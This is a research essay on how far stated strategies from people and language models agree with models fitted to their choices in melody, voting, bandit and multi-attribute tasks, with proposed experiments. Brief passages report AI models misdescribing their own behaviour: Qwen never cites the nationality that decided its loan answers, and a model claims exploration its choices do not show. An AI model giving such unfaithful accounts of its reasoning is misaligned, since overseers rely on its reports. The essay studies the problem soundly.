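A study of melody learning shows how easily a general answer can match a specific theory. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), Zhou, Nagy and colleagues had 96 people reproduce five melodies note by note, recall them in segments and then improvise a continuation. In the researchers' preferred model, the learner stores each melody as a short program and keeps two libraries of reusable parts, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. This model fitted best for 53 people, a version with a single shared library for 21, and a fixed grammar without a library for 17.

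Afterwards the participants answered the question "What strategy did you use?" One wrote, "I tried to find patterns in the jumps or repetitions." Zhou and colleagues consider such answers closely in line with their model, and they support this with quotations rather than a score. The quotations are evidence against the idea that people memorised isolated notes. But a learner with one library, or with none, also looks for patterns and could give the same answer, so the quotations are about as likely under the two-library model's nearest rivals as under the model itself.

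The participants' choices didn't fully establish which kind of learner they were. When the researchers simulated learners of every type and fitted all the models to them, only 76 percent of the learners best fitted by the two-library model actually had two libraries. A more specific report, such as "I reused this bit within the tune but dropped it for the next one", would have helped to tell the models apart.

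One experiment can show why a language model's stated strategy matches its fitted parameters. Researchers would use Plunkett and colleagues' method to train versions of the model to play with different values of φ. They would then show every version the same two transcripts, one with many tries of less-known machines and one with few, and ask about its own strategy after each. If the answers vary with the trained φ, the model has information about itself that the transcripts don't contain. If they vary with the transcript, the model is inferring its strategy from what it was shown. If they never change, it is repeating standard advice.

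### When the words claim exploration and the fit shows none

Suppose the choices favour greedy play by 9 to 1, but the model says that it explored uncertain machines. If this report has the same ratio of 3 as before, the odds of greedy play fall to 3 to 1. Greedy play is still more likely, but its probability drops from 90 to 75 percent.

This assumes the odds of 9 to 1 are right. They have to come from the probabilities each algorithm assigns to the choices, not from the sign of φ. In the four-armed task, UCB itself produced a φ of about −10, so an analyst who treats a negative φ as evidence against UCB could count evidence for the claim as evidence against it.

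If the fit is sound, the model may have intended to explore but failed to, as Gemma 2 did when it left buttons untried. It may also have explored only in the early rounds, or its claim may be unrelated to its choices.

A single position in the four-armed task could separate most of these possibilities. The history would show 20 plays of arm A, the latest 50 rounds ago, and five plays of arm B, all within the last ten rounds. Both arms have averaged 50 points, the level to which payoffs drift back, so their estimated values are equal. The other two arms are clearly worse, and the last choice was one of them, so repetition favours neither A nor B. UCB picks B because it has fewer plays. A player that accounts for drift, as a positive φ implies, picks A because its payoff has had longer to change. If the claim has no bearing on the model's choices, the model should pick A and B about equally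 often over many reruns (with the arms' names swapped in half of them). If the trace names B as the arm to explore and the model then picks another arm, the model failed to carry out its plan.

People's stated strategies conflict with fitted models too. In *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) collected more than 14,000 votes from 520 people. Each person played up to 36 rounds, seeing a poll for three candidates and casting a vote in each. Most players earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing for the third. The researchers fitted several voting models to each person's votes and tested them on votes not used in the fitting.

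Some players described a strategy that corresponds to one of the models. One player aimed to back whoever had the best chance of defeating the candidate who paid nothing, which roughly means choosing the better-paying of the two leading candidates. But Fairstein and colleagues report that another model often predicted a player's votes more accurately than the one the player described. Some people who said they would never vote for their least preferred candidate did so anyway. The researchers don't say how often either happened, so their results can't provide a ratio.

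The researchers suggest that a mismatch could come from noisy voting, a change of strategy during the game or poor self-knowledge. The fits may also be wrong. Their own model has two adjustable parameters and can imitate several simpler rules, and it did well at predicting many of the voters who had described a specific strategy. Even if a person followed their stated rule, the more flexible model could fit their votes better. The opposite error is also possible, because the researchers think a simple rule sometimes fit better only because each person cast too few votes for them to fit their own model properly.

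Many rounds couldn't distinguish between the strategies. In the 36-round experiment, the researchers' model mispredicted about 11 percent of votes when a player's favourite led the poll, and 40 percent when the order in the poll was the reverse of the player's preferences. A test of a stated strategy would need many more of these reversed polls.

People's statements about whether they had changed strategy did carry some information. In the 36-round experiment, 63 percent of those who answered the question said they had kept the same strategy throughout, and 18 percent said they had changed it. The model's average error was about 24 percent for people who reported a constant strategy and 30 percent for those who reported a change.

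### When the words leave out a habit

A positive repetition bonus ρ suggests that a model tends to repeat its last choice. A model's failure to mention this habit seems to be evidence against it, but may count for very little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of models with the habit mention it unprompted, and 1 percent of models without it wrongly claim to have it. Silence is then 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96, times as likely from a model with the habit as from one without it. For comparison, Qwen never gave nationality as a reason in the loan study, although nationality decided almost every answer.

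The fit could also be wrong. Fitting the purely greedy algorithm with forced first tries gave a ρ of 12.5, although that algorithm has no rule for repetition. Running the model on two histories that differ only in the last choice, as described earlier, would separate this error from a real omission. If the model is more likely to pick the arm it has just played, the habit is real and the model left it out of its stated strategy. If its choices don't change, something else produced the positive ρ.

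When a model doesn't mention a habit, the omission is very weak evidence that it lacks the habit, but its answer to a direct question can be useful evidence. If 60 percent of models with the habit would say "yes" when asked, compared with 10 percent of models without it, a "yes" is 6 times as likely from a model with the habit as from one without it, and a "no" is 0.44 times as likely.

Even a careful reporter might miss an influence on repetition that has little to do with strategy, such as having to walk to each option. In *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (Huang, Xu and Wilson, 2026), 90 university participants chose between two laptops. One gave a point 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the better laptop changed from time to time. In one condition both laptops were within arm's reach, and in the other participants had to walk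 to them. Participants who started with the walking condition repeated their choices less often in it than in the arm's-reach condition that followed. Those who started with the arm's-reach condition showed no significant difference. Accuracy was the same in both conditions.

After each condition, 48 of the participants described in writing how they had made their decisions. Huang and colleagues left these descriptions for later work. Their data therefore include both stated strategies and choices for a reversal task, but only from people, and the two have not yet been compared.

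### When the words name a rule outside the fitted equation

Researchers can compare a report with a fit only if the equation has a parameter for what the report describes. One of the bandit strategies that Correa and colleagues found in their search over programs ignores losses. They relate it to rodents that learned only from rewards in a reversal task. If a model's report were "I count each machine's wins and ignore its losses", neither the delta rule with a single learning rate α nor the equation with β, φ and ρ could represent that strategy.

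Fitting a delta-rule learner to a model's choices would still produce a learning rate if the model were actually counting wins. Suppose machine A has alternated between wins and losses for ten plays, beginning with a win, and machine B has won all three of its plays. A player that counts wins prefers A, by five to three, while a player that compares averages prefers B, by 1.0 to 0.5. A delta-rule learner that starts from zero with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 also prefers A, which it values at 0.31, compared with 0.27 for B. An analyst who saw the model make many choices like this might conclude that it learns slowly, and might dismiss its report of counting wins as a mistake.

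The model's stated rule may be correct, with the slow learning rate only an approximation to it. Or the fitted equation may be correct and the stated rule wrong, or the model may use another rule that neither captures. To find out, researchers can write the stated rule as a program and look for a history in which it and the equation predict different choices. In this example, adding ten losses to machine A's record is enough. The stated rule counts wins, so it still predicts A, which still has five. Under the fitted delta rule, A's value falls to 0.11, so the equation now predicts B. If the model picks A in most reruns, the stated rule describes it better than the equation does. If it mostly picks B, the stated rule is wrong, and if it shows no clear preference, neither rule describes it.

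A model's report can also suggest an algorithm that nobody had thought of testing. The likelihood ratio doesn't measure this benefit, because it compares only algorithms that are already being considered. Even a report that the model inferred from its transcript can be useful if it points to a pattern that the fitted equation leaves out.

In the study by Xie and colleagues, a language model wrote programs to explain people's choices between gambles. People's words may have helped because the model otherwise had only nine choices from each person. Nine choices between two options allow 512 different sequences, so many programs can account for the same one. When the spoken reasoning was added, 57 percent of the programs that compared the gambles directly were replaced by programs that first work out a combined value for each gamble, although some other people's programs changed in the opposite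 direction. Three hundred rounds would rule out more programs, so the words would add less. A rule that the words suggest also needs to be tested on new choices, since the words may have been chosen to fit the old ones.

### How informative people's reports are

The ratios so far are invented because nobody has measured them for language models in a bandit task. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such ratios are above 1 for people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what influences their choices. On this view, people infer their explanations afterwards from what they can see of their own behaviour and from common ideas about why people do things, so an outsider with the same information could give the same explanation. If that were always so, P(R | C, H1) and P(R | C, H2) would be equal and the reports would add no evidence beyond the choices.

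*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which of three shortcuts, if any, they had used, such as deciding by a single attribute. The researchers also estimated these weights and shortcuts from the choices.

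The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies with homes, and .57 in the study with films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of .44. The overall method of choosing was harder to report, with between 35 and 47 percent of participants describing it correctly, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

To test Nisbett and Wilson's explanation, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about the weights and method. These observers saw the same choices and had much the same common knowledge, but their average correlations were lower, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their decisions that observers didn't get from the choices. That knowledge could have come from private theories about themselves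 rather than direct access to the process. However, observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than others, which counts against at least one version of the private-theories explanation.

In one result, people who had used a shortcut, according to the fit, were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not, which is close to a measured likelihood ratio of 2. At even odds, such a report raises the probability that the person used the shortcut to 67 percent. This assumes we haven't seen the person's choices, which may already provide some of the same information. But the fits sometimes misclassify people, which would make the true ratio larger than 2.

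These conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices. In the studies with homes, about half of the participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the average correlations were still .75 and .82 when those participants were excluded. Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained much of the difference. An average ratio is therefore a poor guide to any one person's report.

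The study also shows how an equation that assumes a single strategy can make accurate self-reports look wrong. According to the fits, only 40 percent of participants weighed all the attributes and added them together. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier research assumed everyone did this. Under that assumption, a person who decided by one attribute and said so could be judged to have poor self-knowledge.

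Another reply to Nisbett and Wilson, in line with Ericsson and Simon's theory, is that reports made during a task are more accurate than reasons given later. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* tested such reports in two experiments where people thought aloud while choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Three language models rated each transcript on whether the person evaluated each option separately or compared the options one feature at a time. Differences between people in these ratings matched the differences found by comparing computational models of their choices.

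In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how to decide, and the ratings reflected the resulting changes in strategy. This is stronger evidence because researchers can check what participants said against the instruction, without relying on a model fit. However, participants may have repeated parts of the instruction aloud, which would make the strategies easier to tell apart than usual.

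### Why these ratios may not hold for language models

Asking people to put their thinking into words seems to change their behaviour very little. In Huang and colleagues' reversal task, participants who wrote about their strategy did not differ significantly from the others in accuracy (p = .739) or in how often they repeated a choice (p = .187), though there were a few weak interactions with the other conditions. This is only modest evidence, because the researchers added the question partway through the study instead of assigning it at random, and with groups of 48 and 42 people they could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no sign that thinking aloud changes behaviour, although they also cite a 1989 study that did find an effect.

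A psychologist can treat a person's spoken reasoning as a by-product of a process that would have run in much the same way in silence. The evidence suggests that this doesn't hold for language models, since Zhang and colleagues found that φ changed when the models wrote out their reasoning. H1 and H2 therefore have to describe the model under the same instruction that produced the report.

Fluent text is also weaker evidence from a language model than from a person. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the spoken reasoning of students working with a tutoring program, and describes its continuations as overly coherent, verbose and confident compared with what the students said next. The model was imitating students, not explaining its own choices. But if models produce an orderly rationale whatever they are doing, such a rationale is about equally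 likely under H1 and H2. A person's hesitation or change of mind can show that they had no settled rule, and a model's text may lack such signs.

Morris and colleagues' participants had to recall how they had made 100 choices, while a language model usually has every choice and reward in its prompt. An equally accurate report is therefore less impressive from a model than from a person.

Measuring a ratio requires players who use different rules. Morris and colleagues could measure one because some people used a shortcut and others didn't. Three hundred runs of one language model show how often it gives a report under the algorithm it uses, but not how often it would give the same report under another.

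Researchers could fill this gap with models trained to follow known rules. They could hold C constant by putting an identical history in every prompt, which is impossible with people, and measure P(R | C, H1) and P(R | C, H2) directly. If 12 of 20 models trained with an uncertainty bonus reported exploring uncertain machines, and 4 of 20 trained without one did, the estimated ratio would be 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 7.7. With 100 models of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.6. The estimate would apply with less certainty to a model that learned its rule in ordinary training, because it might be less able to describe that rule.
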